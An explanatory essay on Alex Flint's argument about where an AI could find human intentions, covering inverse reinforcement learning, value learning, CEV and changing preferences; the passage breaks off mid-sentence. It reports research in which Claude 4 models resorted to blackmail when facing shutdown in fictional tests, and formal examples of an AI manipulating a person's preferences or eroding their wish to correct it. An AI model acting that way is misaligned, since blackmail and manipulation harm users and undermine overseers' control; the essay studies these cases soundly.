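# Alex Flint's "Where are intentions to be found?"

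## The idea that an AI could learn what is good by examining people

"Where are intentions to be found?" is an essay on AI design that Alex Flint published online in April 2021. It concerns a common plan for making powerful AI beneficial, in which the designers leave the goal open and the AI works out what it should do by studying humans. Flint asks which part of the physical world contains the information such an AI would need, and why anyone should believe that this part is a human brain or body.

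Flint describes himself as an independent researcher in AI alignment, the study of how to build AI systems that reliably do good. He previously worked on navigation software and self-driving cars, and founded a company to build food-delivery robots.

### Why designers want an AI to find its own goal

The plan starts from the premise that nobody can define "beneficial" precisely enough to give the definition to a powerful machine. Flint imagines an AI meant to help a whole rainforest flourish, including the people and the many other species living there. Its designer would have to specify how to weigh one species' welfare against another's, how to measure welfare, and whether welfare is the right thing to measure.

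Cruder goals go wrong quickly. At a seminar Flint attended, the computer scientist Michael Littman described a study in which people had to teach a virtual dog to reach a door without treading on flowers. Most of them rewarded the dog for walking on the path as well as for reaching the door, so it could earn the most reward by pacing up and down the path forever.

Value learning is the usual name for the alternative: having an AI work out what to aim for from evidence about people, instead of giving it a fixed goal. According to LessWrong's *Value Learning*, a reference page on an online forum about reasoning and AI, Daniel Dewey suggested it in 2011. Dewey's agent starts with a pool of possible utility functions, each of which scores every way things might go, and a probability for each function. Evidence shifts the probabilities. The agent values a course of events h at the average score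 across the pool:

value of h = Σ P(U | h) · U(h), summed over every utility function U in the pool

If the agent gives one function a probability of 0.7 and another 0.3, an outcome that scores 10 on the first and 0 on the second has an expected score of 7.

Flint's reason for building a machine to serve values that people already serve is that an advanced AI could carry them out at a speed and scope that people cannot manage. That power also raises the stakes, because whatever the AI takes from people has to be good enough that a world built faithfully on it would be a good world.

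### Inverse reinforcement learning

Flint's standard example of the approach is inverse reinforcement learning, which means inferring a reward function that would explain the behaviour one observes. In ordinary reinforcement learning the designer supplies the reward function R, which assigns a number R(s, a) to taking action a in state s, and the machine searches for behaviour that earns a lot of it. LessWrong's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes the reverse case, where the machine starts from the behaviour and looks for the reward:

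1. The AI records the states a person passes through and the actions the person takes: s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on.
2. It looks for a function R under which those actions were the best available. That is, no other way of acting would have had a higher expected value of R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …, where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.
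3. It adopts R and chooses its own actions to maximize the same sum.

The trouble lies in the search for R, because too many functions pass the test. Take a house with a bedroom, a hallway and a kitchen in a row. Every morning the resident walks from the bedroom through the hallway to the kitchen and stays there. With γ = 0.9, all of these reward functions explain the walk:

- One point for each time step in the kitchen. The resident gets there after two moves and collects 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 8.1. Dawdling would earn less.
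- One point for each move exactly like the ones observed (bedroom to hallway, hallway to kitchen, staying put in the kitchen) and nothing for any other. The walk earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, the most this function can pay.
- Zero for everything. The walk earns nothing, and neither does any alternative, so no alternative beats it.

Suppose a builder now adds a door straight from the bedroom to the kitchen. Under the kitchen reward, using the new door scores 9 points and the old route scores 8.1. Under the reward for exact moves, the old route scores 10 and the new door 9. Under the zero reward, both routes score the same as never getting to breakfast. An AI acting for the resident would therefore behave quite differently depending on which function it had happened to settle on.

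Flint had made the point about exact moves shortly before, in his notes on the Littman seminar. He argued that, without good prior assumptions about which rewards are likely, any behaviour can be explained by a reward for exactly that behaviour. Designers can supply those assumptions, but then they have to write good assumptions about reward functions instead of a good reward function.

More observations of the same kind do not help. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) points out that several reward functions often fit equally well even with infinite data. It also works out how much ambiguity remains with different kinds of evidence, including expert demonstrations and comparisons between courses of action. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) credits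 the basic observation to a 1998 paper by Russell and offers a partial remedy. It models a person who usually picks the better action. An observer who sees this person pursue the same reward under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, can recover the reward up to a constant. In the house example, that would mean watching what the resident does once the new door is there.

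Even in this friendlier model, a large ambiguity remains if there is only one environment. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows that expert behaviour determines the reward only up to a "potential" that depends on the state. If we choose any number Φ(s) for each state s and add γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward for every step, the additions cancel over a whole run except for −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the person's starting state. Every way of acting gains or loses the same amount, so we cannot tell from behaviour which version of the reward the person has.

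If the model assumes that an agent maximizes its reward perfectly, no single experiment can rule out a reward of zero, because an agent that cares about nothing may do anything, including imitate someone with a real goal. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) therefore defines success as recovering the true reward whenever that reward is not constant. Assuming a non-constant reward seems reasonable for human subjects, since people want things.

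All this work concerns how well an AI can interpret the evidence it has. Flint's worry would remain even if the work succeeded completely, because he doubts that the evidence contains what the AI needs.

### Extraction-oriented AI

Flint treats inverse reinforcement learning as one kind of what he calls extraction-oriented AI, in which a system examines some part of the world and uses what it finds there to act on the whole world. The designer has to choose which region to examine, what to extract from it, and how the AI acts on the result. The region might be a whole society instead of one person. The AI might extract a policy, meaning a rule for what to do in each situation, as imitation learning does. And it might act as a satisficer, which settles for a good enough outcome, instead of an optimizer, which seeks the best one.

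Two more elaborate schemes, HCH and AI debate, fit the same description. In HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH", a simulated person answers a question with help from copies of itself, each of which can consult further copies, so that the whole tree can think for much longer than any one person could. In AI debate, two AI systems argue for rival answers in front of a human judge, and training rewards the winner, in the hope that a true claim is easier to defend than a false one. Both came up in the comments under Flint's essay as common ways of leaving hard philosophical questions to wise humans.

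| Method | Region examined | What the AI extracts | How it acts on the result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | A person taking actions | A reward function | Maximizes that reward |
| Imitation learning | A person taking actions | A policy | Does what the person would do |
| HCH | A person answering questions | A model of how the person answers | Runs many linked copies and follows their answer |
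| AI debate | A person judging arguments | Verdicts on which side argued better | Follows the answer that wins |

Debate doesn't quite fit the definition, because the debaters can bring in facts from anywhere and only the standard for weighing them has to come from the judge. Simulated deliberation has a different problem. Someone must decide where the process starts and what rules it follows. Flint asked on what basis they would decide, in a later exchange about modelling human values and then letting the models evolve (*All of Alex Flint's Comments + Replies*).

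### Where a present-day model gets its values

Flint did not discuss how companies now give chatbots their values, but his three choices can describe those methods. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published a good deal about its own methods.

A language model first learns to predict a vast amount of human writing. The region it examines is the written record, it extracts a sense of what tends to come next, and it acts by continuing the text in front of it. It also picks up expectations about how AIs behave. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, investigated why Claude 4 models sometimes resorted to blackmail in fictional dilemmas where they faced a shutdown. Their best explanation is that safety training had left gaps, where the model fell back on the text it had first learned from, including science fiction, and treated the prompt as the opening of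 a dramatic story. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

Human ratings are another source. People compare a chatbot's answers, a separate "preference model" learns to predict their verdicts, and training pushes the chatbot towards answers that score well. Here the region is a set of human judgments and the process extracts a scoring function from it, so the method is closely related to inverse reinforcement learning. Scores of this kind can fail to carry over to new settings. When Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on examples in which an assistant turned down the chance to misbehave, its rate of misbehaviour on their tests fell only from 22% to 15%. Choosing the examples by preference-model score worked even less well, in their view because the preference model of the time was a poor guide to proper conduct in such situations.

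Anthropic also trains its models on a written statement of values. Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026), on the podcast *Scaling Laws*, discuss how the company uses this 20,000-word "constitution" in both supervised learning, where the model copies worked examples, and reinforcement learning. The region in this case is a document that people at one company wrote. The model is meant to extract the document's principles and the reasons for them, and to apply them with judgment. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) does not try to settle what goodness is. By "good values" it means genuine care joined to practical wisdom, not "a fixed set of 'correct' values". The summary in *Claude's new constitution* adds, as a safeguard for the present period, that Claude should not undermine appropriate human mechanisms for overseeing AI.

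Kutasov and colleagues report an experiment in which training on documents about the constitution, together with stories about admirable AIs, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Reasons helped more than examples, as the 15% rate fell to about 3% when the training transcripts showed the assistant thinking through the ethics of its refusal. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the assistant advises a user who faces a dilemma, did better still, but only because Claude had first rewritten the answers to fit the constitution; without that step the rate was 19%. So the region in this experiment includes both the document and an AI's reading of it. The gain from spelling out reasons also recalls the resident of the house, whose purpose in walking could not be learned from the walk alone.

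### What Flint asks and what he concludes

In all of these schemes, the AI's actions depend on what some region contains. Flint wants the designer to explain why the information inside that region is relevant to how the world should go and the information outside it is not. Nobody would accept a human toe or a rabbit as the region, and he asks why people are so much more confident about a brain. He concludes that anyone who relies on finding the information in the brain should have a good account of how it got there, and he has not seen one. He writes, "It is not obvious to me that it is in there," but he does not claim that the brain lacks it.

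Flint is looking for information about far more than what people currently want. An AI could use this information to decide whether preferences are the right basis for its actions, whether the preferences of other living things should count, and where the line falls between moral patients, the beings whose interests matter for their own sake, and everything else. The AI itself might be a moral patient, and Flint allows that "moral patient" may be the wrong concept. He is much less sceptical about finding a person's current intentions. In a comment on his seminar notes, he called it highly plausible that one could read them from the physical state of the person's head.

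## Whether a toe, a rabbit or a brain contains the needed information

Flint tests people's confidence that the brain contains the needed information by starting with regions nobody would choose. He imagines his rainforest as a closed physical system into which someone plans to put a powerful AI to reduce disease, violence and ecological destruction. The builder hopes to avoid having to define flourishing by examining one part of the forest and basing the AI on what they find there.

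### From the toe to the brain

Suppose the part is one person's right toe. The builder studies it for aeons, models it, puts it in simulated environments and waits for it to reach "reflective equilibrium with itself", the state in which a thinker's judgments and principles no longer conflict. Flint expects readers to say this won't work because the information isn't in the toe. He thinks they would say the same even if the method came from a future computer scientist and was unlike anything in today's machine learning.

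The builder's revised plan is to examine a live rabbit. A rabbit perceives things and wants things, so the usual methods can at least be applied to it. The builder could extrapolate what the rabbit would do with more time to consider the consequences, give it a powerful computer, or evolve it through many simulated generations. The builder could also let the rabbit consult statistical imitations of itself, which is roughly HCH with a rabbit in place of the human. The aim is still to benefit the whole forest, so Flint warns against taking this as a dispute over whether the AI should serve rabbits or humans. He asks whether superhuman engineers could build such an AI if they could study only a single rabbit.

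Flint then turns to the human brain, where the proposed methods sound more plausible. Some people would simulate the brain from its neural structure and question the simulation, and others would model it from its responses to chosen inputs. Flint asks whether the brain contains the needed information, as he did with the rabbit.

The brain is a better candidate than the toe or the rabbit, because people think about what would be good for a forest, argue about it and sometimes change their minds. But a person can have opinions about how to weigh rabbits against trees without having the information that would settle the question.

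Even for facts about one person, it is odd to look only inside the skull. A commenter under the essay pointed out that a visitor to his bedroom would find his thoughts all over the walls and whiteboards, and could learn more about him there than from his body if he were in a coma.

### Why cleverer modelling does not help

Flint can ignore the details of the builder's method because the AI's actions will be a function of how matter is arranged in the chosen region. Flint writes that "no amount of modelling wizardry changes this functional dependence". If the rest of the forest had been different but the region the same, the builder would have ended up with the same AI.

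Information theory gives a precise version of the point, though Flint doesn't use it. Let T be the answer to some question, such as which policy would be best for the forest. Let R be the state of the region, and X anything the AI computes from R alone. The mutual information between T and R is the number of bits by which learning R reduces uncertainty about T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

Here H(T), the entropy of T, is the uncertainty before anyone looks, roughly the number of yes-or-no questions it would take to pin T down. H(T | R) is the average uncertainty left after looking. A standard theorem, the data-processing inequality, then gives

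I(T; X) ≤ I(T; R)

The reason is simple. X came from R, so someone who already knows R learns nothing more about T from X.

If eight policies are equally likely to be the best, the uncertainty is three bits. If the AI can learn only one bit from the region, namely whether the best policy is among the first four or the last four, then four candidates remain. Its best guess now has a one in four chance of being right, up from one in eight, and simulating the region for longer will not improve those odds.

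But the AI need not rely on the region alone, because the designers know things too. If we call their knowledge D, the ceiling rises to

I(T; R, D) = I(T; D) + I(T; R | D)

Suppose the designers have already narrowed the eight policies to two (two bits) and the region settles which of the two is better (one bit). The AI then finds the best policy every time. The two sources can also identify the best policy together when each is useless alone. Suppose the policies are numbered 0 to 7 and the region holds a random number in that range. The designers hold another number in that range, chosen so that the two add up to the best policy's number, after subtracting 8 if the sum is over 7. So a region that looks useless might contain exactly what a well-informed designer lacks.

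Real designers would contribute a good deal to the result. They would choose a brain over a toe, decide how long a simulated person deliberates, and write the questions. Flint's builder is confused about what "benefit" means but knows other things. Still, the more the result depends on these choices, the less sense it makes to say that the answer was in the brain.

Mutual information is also no help in locating truths that pure reasoning could reach. The millionth decimal digit of pi has only one possible value, so its entropy is zero, and so is its mutual information with any region. A computer can still calculate it without examining any part of the world. If truths about what is good are like this, it is a mistake to ask where they are located. A brain might still be worth copying because it reasons well, even if it doesn't contain any answers yet.

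In a later discussion of whether language models could do alignment research, Flint argued that a person can't become an expert at a game, no matter how intelligent they are, if nobody tells them the rules or lets them play it. An AI that reasons about the forest would likewise need to know about the forest and what its builder is asking. This is a weaker requirement than finding the answer to the ethical question in some region, and the builder could meet it by letting the AI look around.

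### The falling apple

One commenter doubted that examining a toe would be useless. An advanced AI could discover general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, from a few frames of a falling apple, the commenter wrote, so it might also be able to infer something about human, rabbit or rainforest values from a toe. The commenter was more worried that an AI could read many sets of values into a toe and might settle on one that nobody had in mind. Inverse reinforcement learning has the same problem, because many reward functions fit the same behaviour.

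The apple example comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. The blogger titotal argues that his passage is wrong, or at least misleading. On titotal's reading, the passage claims that a superintelligence with no other information would rank Newton's law of gravity near the top of the possible laws after seeing three frames of the falling apple, and would give general relativity fairly good odds after seeing one frame of the apple and one of a blade of grass.

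It helps to work out what three frames contain. If the apple's heights at equal intervals t are h₀, h₁ and h₂, its acceleration is

(h₂ − 2h₁ + h₀) / t²

The acceleration is a single number, and the AI can calculate it only if it knows the time interval and the scale of the picture. It doesn't show that the pull depends on mass or weakens with the square of the distance. The rule "things near the ground fall with this acceleration" fits it. General relativity fits too, but Newton's law is far shorter to write down and predicts the same fall. General relativity is arguably close to inevitable for anyone who starts from quantum field theory and assumes the right kind of particle, but that is a lot to start from, and hardly any of it came from the apple.

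A toe is a much richer sample than three frames, since it has bones, nerves, scars and DNA. An AI that already knew some biology could probably work out that the toe's owner walked upright and belonged to a social species. Flint grants in his reply that a toe might contain the information, but says that the commenter has something too concrete in mind, since values may not be the right thing to look for. He asks whether it makes sense to treat a rainforest as an agent and infer its value function, and whether we would be glad afterwards that we had done so.

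It is a fair reply, but if nobody can say what would count as evidence about the right approach, nobody can show either that the toe contains such evidence or that the brain lacks it.

Another commenter accepted that one person at one moment may not contain everything an AI should learn, but thought examining the person would still be very useful. An AI that extrapolated from one human's values probably wouldn't turn the world into paperclips, the stock example of a powerful machine with a pointless goal, though it might still do the sort of bad things that humans do. In the example with eight policies, one bit only doubles the chance of picking the best, but that bit is very valuable if the four policies it rules out are the catastrophic ones. Flint is asking for more than avoiding catastrophe, so the two positions are compatible.

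### Information that is present and information that is usable

To say that information is "in" a toe or a brain, we need a test for when it is there. Flint (2021) looks for a closely related test in *The accumulation of knowledge*, a series of posts he began a month after the essay. He tries to work out what it means, at the level of physics, for knowledge to build up in one region of a closed system. He first considers whether the region comes to resemble its surroundings, but this test fails because a computer can store a map as zeros and ones that look nothing like the territory. He next considers mutual information.

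Flint pictures a shipping container that holds a computer with a camera. The computer's program scans the container for a certain object and records the object's location in memory. Mutual information can't be measured from a single snapshot, because it depends on probabilities over many possible arrangements. So an experimenter would repeat the process many times with the object in different places. After each scan, the state of the memory would match the object's position, and the experimenter could detect the match without knowing how the computer represents positions, or even that it is a computer.

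The counterexample is the computer's case. Light from the object falls on the case as well as on the camera, and each photon may excite an electron or break a chemical bond, so over time the object's position leaves an imprint on everything in its line of sight. If knowledge were just mutual information, the case could have as much knowledge of the object as the computer does, even though the case can't use it. Flint concludes that knowledge requires information that is also useful and accessible.

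Mutual information also fails to measure self-knowledge. An object's mutual information with itself always equals its entropy, so even a rock would count as a perfect map of itself. A computer that maps its own processor with an electron microscope is surely learning something, but the measure shows no gain.

Some readers defended mutual information. One pointed out that other influences also leave marks on the case, and that if we know nothing about them, they can hide the object's position as a random key hides a message. Another noted that detecting the imprint on the case takes extremely fine measurement, while much coarser measurement is enough to read the computer's memory. This suggests testing how usable the information is by measuring how much of the mutual information remains when the instruments have limited precision. A third reader thought mutual information was the right definition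 as long as one also specifies the level of detail. Flint conceded to this reader that one can extract knowledge about human affairs from the quantum structure of a rock that has been orbiting the Earth.

That concession makes it harder to rule out the toe. If a rock in orbit carries traces of human affairs, a toe that has spent decades attached to a human must carry many more. For any fact that leaves physical traces, it is risky to insist that the toe contains no information about it, and much safer to say that nobody could get the information out. But whether information is usable depends on the method, and Flint means his argument to hold for any method, even those of engineers far more capable than we are.

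The brain has one advantage under this distinction. A brain holds what its owner knows in a form that already guides speech and action, so we can learn much of it by asking questions. But the owner may not know what would be good for the forest.

Flint's series gives counterexamples to four definitions of knowledge, the last of which ties knowledge to the actions it brings about. In *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action*, he still asks what makes an artifact inscribed with instructions for building advanced technology so different from an ordinary rock, or from a video camera that has been drifting through space and recording since the universe began.

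### From the brain back to DNA

Flint also asks how far back in time the information goes. If an adult's brain contains it, does a child's brain, an embryo or a strand of human DNA? Does the DNA of an ape ancestor, or of the first organism to have any? Someone with a method for finding the information in an adult's brain could apparently simulate a precursor's development from its blueprint, then use the method on the result.

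Nearly every cell in a toe carries its owner's full DNA, so if human DNA contains the needed information, a toe does too. Flint doesn't mention this consequence. Anyone who thinks a brain contains the information but a toe doesn't has to explain what development adds.

A brain grows out of DNA together with a womb, food, parents, a language and a long run of accidents. To simulate how a strand of DNA develops into a brain, a simulator needs information about all of these. Whoever writes the simulation must get that information from outside the DNA, so the region examined is no longer just the DNA. A growing person isn't a closed system, so even if physics preserves all the information in a closed system as a whole, the DNA alone need not contain the information found in the brain.

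The human genome is too small to list the brain's connections one by one, which leaves room for the world's contribution. The genome has about three billion letters, each one of four, so it can hold at most about six billion bits. A brain has something like 100 trillion synapses, the connections between its nerve cells, or roughly 17,000 for every bit in the genome. The synapse count comes from a comment under *The heritability of human values*. The commenter guesses that thousands of lines of code might describe our inborn reward circuitry, while an adult's likes and desires might take millions or billions.

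The gap in size between the genome and the brain's wiring doesn't settle whether the genome contains the needed information. A short program can print endless digits of pi, so a small genome could in principle produce an elaborate brain. Much of the detail in the wiring may also be noise unrelated to anyone's values. And an answer to Flint's question might be short, perhaps no more than a page.

Alex Turner's *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022) gives a more specific reason to doubt that DNA contains human values. It is hard to scan a trained neural network and find where it represents trees, and Turner argues that it is hard in the same way for the genome to locate concepts in the brain. A child learns the concept of death, which probably won't form at a predictable place, so the genome can't specify a circuit that detects thoughts of death and responds with fear.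 Turner infers that many other values and biases can't be hardcoded either. This left him with the puzzle of why people nearly always end up caring about other people if the genome can't even locate thoughts about people.

One reply to Turner was that the genome could identify a concept by examples. It might encode a few pictures of trees, and once the brain had formed, some mechanism could find the neuron that responded to them most strongly and connect it to whatever the genome required. The commenter didn't believe that this literally happens, and offered it only to show that the genome could in principle access learned concepts. Someone else found it hard to tell whether there was any real disagreement, since the same mechanism could be called a "roundabout method" or direct specification, and thought "inaccessible" too strong a word. Turner answered that he had gone back and forth over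 whether to write "seem inaccessible" in the title.

On either view, the brain gets its concept of a tree from encounters with trees, and the genome contributes ways of learning and perhaps a few pointers. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Human Genome's Tangled Physicality May Confound AI* (2026) makes a similar point about biology in general, describing the genome as neither a blueprint nor an algorithm. If that is right, one can't simply run Flint's imagined strand of DNA forward.

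But Turner's argument is about what a genome can do inside a body, and an AI that studies a genome from outside may be able to do more. For example, genes for digesting milk in adulthood are a clue that someone's ancestors kept dairy animals. Behaviour genetics offers further evidence, which *The heritability of human values* uses against shard theory, the account of values as learned from experience that Turner developed with Quintin Pope. Heritability is the share of the differences among people in a population that is associated with differences in their genes. If values are heritable, someone who knows the world two neighbours grew up in can learn something from their DNA about how their values will differ. It doesn't follow that someone who knew nothing of that world could learn much from the DNA.

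The regress can also lead outwards from the brain instead of back in time. In a later exchange about what fixes the meaning of a concept, Flint suggested that finding out what "thermodynamics" refers to may require studying not only the concept but also the people who shaped it and their goals. Ramana Kumar replied that this shaping doesn't always require a mind, and that for some questions the whole history of life on Earth, or of the universe, may matter. If "flourishing" is a concept of that kind, someone who found it in a villager's brain would still have to look elsewhere to learn what it means.

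## Whether a person's intentions are fixed inside the person

Flint's second argument is that intentions can change over time. Even if a person's brain contained everything about what they intend today, they might want something else decades later, when a powerful AI would still be shaping the world. Flint would not trust a scheme that looked for his true intentions in his present body and brain, because he expects outside influences to help form them.

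Flint first made the argument in his notes on Michael Littman's seminar. Littman had surveyed the ways people tell machines what they want, from writing programs to giving rewards and demonstrations. Flint thought that all of these methods assume the person has a fixed intention to communicate.

### The wind monitor

In Flint's example, he sets out to build a wind monitor for paragliders. The first prototypes blow over, so he makes a sturdier frame. The mobile network drops out for longer than he expected, so he changes the code to wait. Then he learns that paragliders care about how much the wind varies as well as its current speed, and he redesigns the display. Finally he discovers that he wants a hobby project rather than a company, so he stops pitching the device to investors.

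The first two changes are not evidence against a fixed intention, since a sturdy frame serves the same aim as a flimsy one. The last change is different because the aim itself is gone. Flint thinks it would be a stretch to say that he had one intention all along and was merely struggling to communicate it. He considers the reply that some higher goal, such as making money, stayed constant, but says this was not his experience in his engineering jobs. He also reports repeatedly overturning his intentions on the largest questions, such as what to do with his life.

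A sceptic could still say that Flint's intention was fixed all along, because he always wanted a company if he turned out to enjoy running one, and a hobby otherwise. With enough conditions like this, a fixed intention will fit any history, just as a reward for making exactly the moves someone made will fit any walk to the kitchen. But an AI that read this intention on the first day wouldn't know which project to help with until someone found out whether Flint enjoys running a company.

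### What is in the head and what isn't

In a comment under the seminar notes, Flint asks readers to imagine a universe with a single human in it, and to say where they would look to find out how this person's intentions will develop. They might draw a boundary around the left foot, the head or the whole body. Things outside each boundary constantly affect what is inside, so it is a very strong claim that nothing crucial lies outside it. Flint accepts that the person's current intentions may well be readable from the head, which would be enough if intentions never changed, but he doesn't believe they are fixed.

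It helps to write the process as a formula:

later intentions = U(present intentions, experience)

U is the update rule, the way a person's present intentions and new experiences together produce their later intentions. The present intentions are plausibly in the head, and so is U, if we let it include memories and habits of thought. But when Flint starts work on the wind monitor, the gales, the network outages and the paragliders' opinions are all somewhere else. After three experiences his intentions are

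U(U(U(present intentions, e₁), e₂), e₃)

and nobody can work this out from U and the present intentions alone, unless the experiences make no difference.

A person's experiences might make no difference to their intentions in the long run. A marble released anywhere in a bowl ends up at the bottom, and perhaps human intentions also end up in one place whatever happens along the way. Examining the person's head would then be enough to find their intentions. Flint's evidence against this is his own history. He doubts that anyone could have found his current intentions by examining his younger self, though he calls this "just introspective conjecture". People who grow up in different societies do come to want different things, which supports him, but someone who believes intentions converge can always say that these people haven't had enough experience yet.

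### Why the usual methods look for fixed values

In a post on the pitfalls of what he calls the agent model, Flint attributes the neglect of this process to that model. In this model, an agent separate from its environment receives observations and acts according to an unchanging policy. The model suits a robot vacuum cleaner, which always runs the same program. The robot may do different things in different rooms, but the rule connecting what it senses to what it does stays the same.

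Inverse reinforcement learning applies this assumption to people. Under the heading "Looking for fixed values", Flint describes an AI that infers one value function from a person's behaviour and then projects it into the future. The AI will go wrong with children, and with adults in the middle of a major change in their lives, because it has to fit a single unchanging function to their behaviour before and after the change. From the wind monitor project, it might conclude that Flint had always valued pitching to investors for a few months and then stopping.

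If a person's values can change arbitrarily at every step, any behaviour can be explained by assigning a separate reward to each step, but this doesn't help predict the next one. Flint concedes that a limit on how fast values change might make the method workable. He also thinks that if every part of a policy can change, much of the mathematics built on the agent model stops working. This is too pessimistic, because a modeller can treat a person's values as one more changing fact about the world and hold fixed only the rule for how they change. Standard planning methods still apply once someone has decided which of the person's changing values the plan should serve.

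### Could an AI supply the experiences itself?

The best reply to Flint is that an AI could read U from the brain and supply the experiences itself. It would know a lot about gales and mobile networks, so it could simulate the whole project and see what Flint ends up wanting. On this view the brain alone is still not enough, because the AI also draws on its knowledge of the world, but a designer might be happy to accept that.

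But someone has to choose the experiences, and different people would choose different ones. In an online discussion of how an AI might work out what a wiser person would want, one participant proposed sending people to the forum LessWrong until they reasoned well enough and then asking them again, and another pointed out that somebody else would send them to church.

The order of experiences can matter as well. Suppose a villager in Flint's rainforest has to weigh people's need for farmland against an old grove of trees. On a scale from 0 (only the farmland counts) to 1 (only the trees count), the villager starts at 0.5. A month with a hungry family moves the villager halfway towards 0, and a month in the grove moves them halfway towards 1.

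- Family first: 0.5 → 0.25 → 0.625.
- Grove first: 0.5 → 0.75 → 0.375.

An AI that spares the grove whenever the number is above 0.5 will spare it in the first case and clear it in the second. It would claim to be acting on the villager's values, but its decision would depend on the order of the two months. More experience of the same kind doesn't remove this dependence. If the two months keep alternating, the villager ends each round near 2/3 when the grove comes last and near 1/3 when the family does. After five rounds, moving the villager's starting point from 0 to 1 would shift the result by less than a thousandth.

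But some learning gives the same result in any order. Suppose the villager thinks it equally likely that felling the grove will or won't dry up the spring. One observation is three times as likely if it will as if it won't, and a second, independent observation is half as likely. In either order, the villager ends up with odds of 3 to 2 that the spring will dry up. So if intentions change only because people learn facts, the AI can supply all the relevant facts in any order. If intentions also change as tastes and loyalties do, the order can decide the outcome. Both kinds of change seem common in people.

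### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed an AI that supplies the experiences. It would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. In his simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so Fred's "volition", in Yudkowsky's sense, is for box B.

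The AI might start from a complete readout of Fred's brain, but it adds its own knowledge, such as which box holds the diamond. It tries to estimate what would happen to a mind that gained new knowledge, thought for a year, or grew up for fifty. Yudkowsky says the AI should not extrapolate who Fred would become if he made his decisions alone in a padded cell, because people develop by dealing with each other. He also makes a version of Flint's point, using his younger self as the example. He says that nothing in a six-month-old's mind specifies that it should become a human adult, and that this goal comes only from genes and parents.

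So the proposal doesn't treat anyone's present intentions as final or look for them only inside the person's head. It also partly answers the problem of order. Yudkowsky calls unpredictability in the extrapolation "spread", and wants the AI to leave options open where humanity's future depends on decisions people haven't made yet. In the villager's case, the AI would notice that the two timetables lead to different results for the grove and leave it alone for now. It could still act on anything that came out the same under both.

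But agreement across timetables means little if the AI tries only a narrow range of them, and the programmers decide how it begins. Yudkowsky accepts this. The starting procedure could rewrite itself, but different starting procedures might lead to different final ones, each the best by its own standard. He doesn't mind, as long as people end up in "a Nice Place to Live". Flint can't dismiss this problem as easily, because his builder doesn't know what would make the forest a nice place to live.

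### Assistance games and corrigibility

An AI could wait for a person to have experiences instead of predicting them. In an assistance game, a framework associated with the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, a person and an AI work together to maximize the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is. The AI treats everything the person says and does as evidence about that reward, so it has a reason to ask questions and accept corrections.

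An AI of this kind would have followed Flint from the start-up to the hobby. But as far as Flint can tell, the standard formulation assumes a fixed intention, so the AI would conclude that he had wanted a hobby all along. That mistake is harmless while the AI keeps listening. But if the AI believes that the reward never changes, its uncertainty tends to shrink as evidence comes in, and eventually it has little reason to ask again.

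One commenter argued that helping something only makes sense if we see it as pursuing a goal. Flint replied that it seems easy to help a tree, by watering it and cleaning parasites off its bark, and asked whether a tree really has goals. The commenter thought that a tree's tendency to take in water and produce fruit would count as one, and suspected that the mathematics could be extended to such cases. Flint found this plausible and "very encouraging", so he objects to the current formulation of assistance games but may accept the general idea.

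Corrigibility means that people can correct or modify an AI after they have switched it on. Flint argues that the case for corrigibility rests on an unstated premise that people can, slowly and with many detours, bring their own intentions into line with what is actually good. If they can, an AI that stays open to their changing intentions will also come into line with what is good. Flint doesn't claim that the premise is true.

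That goes too far, since engineers also want to be able to fix their mistakes, which is useful even if human intentions never improve. But Flint's premise matters for the long run, and it seems less plausible if the AI supplies many of the experiences. An assistant that chooses what its user reads could remain fully open to correction while the user gradually lost any wish to correct it.

### Models of changing preferences

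Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, put this influence into a formal model. They describe a person by a cognitive state θ, which covers anything that affects how the person judges events. The model specifies

P(next s, next θ | s, θ, a)

which is the probability of the next state of the world s and the next θ, given the present ones and the AI's action a. This is an update rule with chance added, and the AI's own actions are among the person's experiences.

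In one example, an AI can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob initially hates the idea, so he rates the first step −100, but once converted he rates every further step +100. An AI that scores each step by Bob's opinion at the time will convert him whenever it plans more than two steps ahead. An AI that always uses his initial opinion will leave him alone, but if Bob had started out as a conspiracy theorist, it would keep him one even after he changed his mind.

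Both of these AIs know Bob's update rule perfectly, but neither the rule nor the numbers include a reason to listen to one Bob over another. Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story with the same mathematics can make the influence look desirable. For example, we might approve of giving piano lessons to a child who hates them at first and later loves them. They compare eight ways of scoring such cases and find that each either risks unwanted influence or is so cautious that doing nothing is often the only acceptable policy. They class coherent extrapolated volition with methods that judge everything by one privileged set of values, and object that picking that set requires a moral choice.

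*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), a later empirical study of people's moral preferences over time, argues that methods based on people's choices are poor at revealing how and why those preferences change. An AI that sees only the choices may not be able to tell a considered change of mind from a careless answer.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, add the person's beliefs and the way the AI presents information to the model. They limit how an AI may change people, instead of having it satisfy the preferences they hold at one moment. One rule requires that people endorse, in hindsight, the path they took. The converted Bob would endorse his, so another rule caps how far the AI may move someone's preferences from where they would have gone under some baseline, such as minimal intervention or, for a pupil, a human tutor. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that their framework needs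 further moral commitments about which changes count as improvements.

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, write out an update rule for whole populations with personal AI assistants. At each step, a user's values V change by

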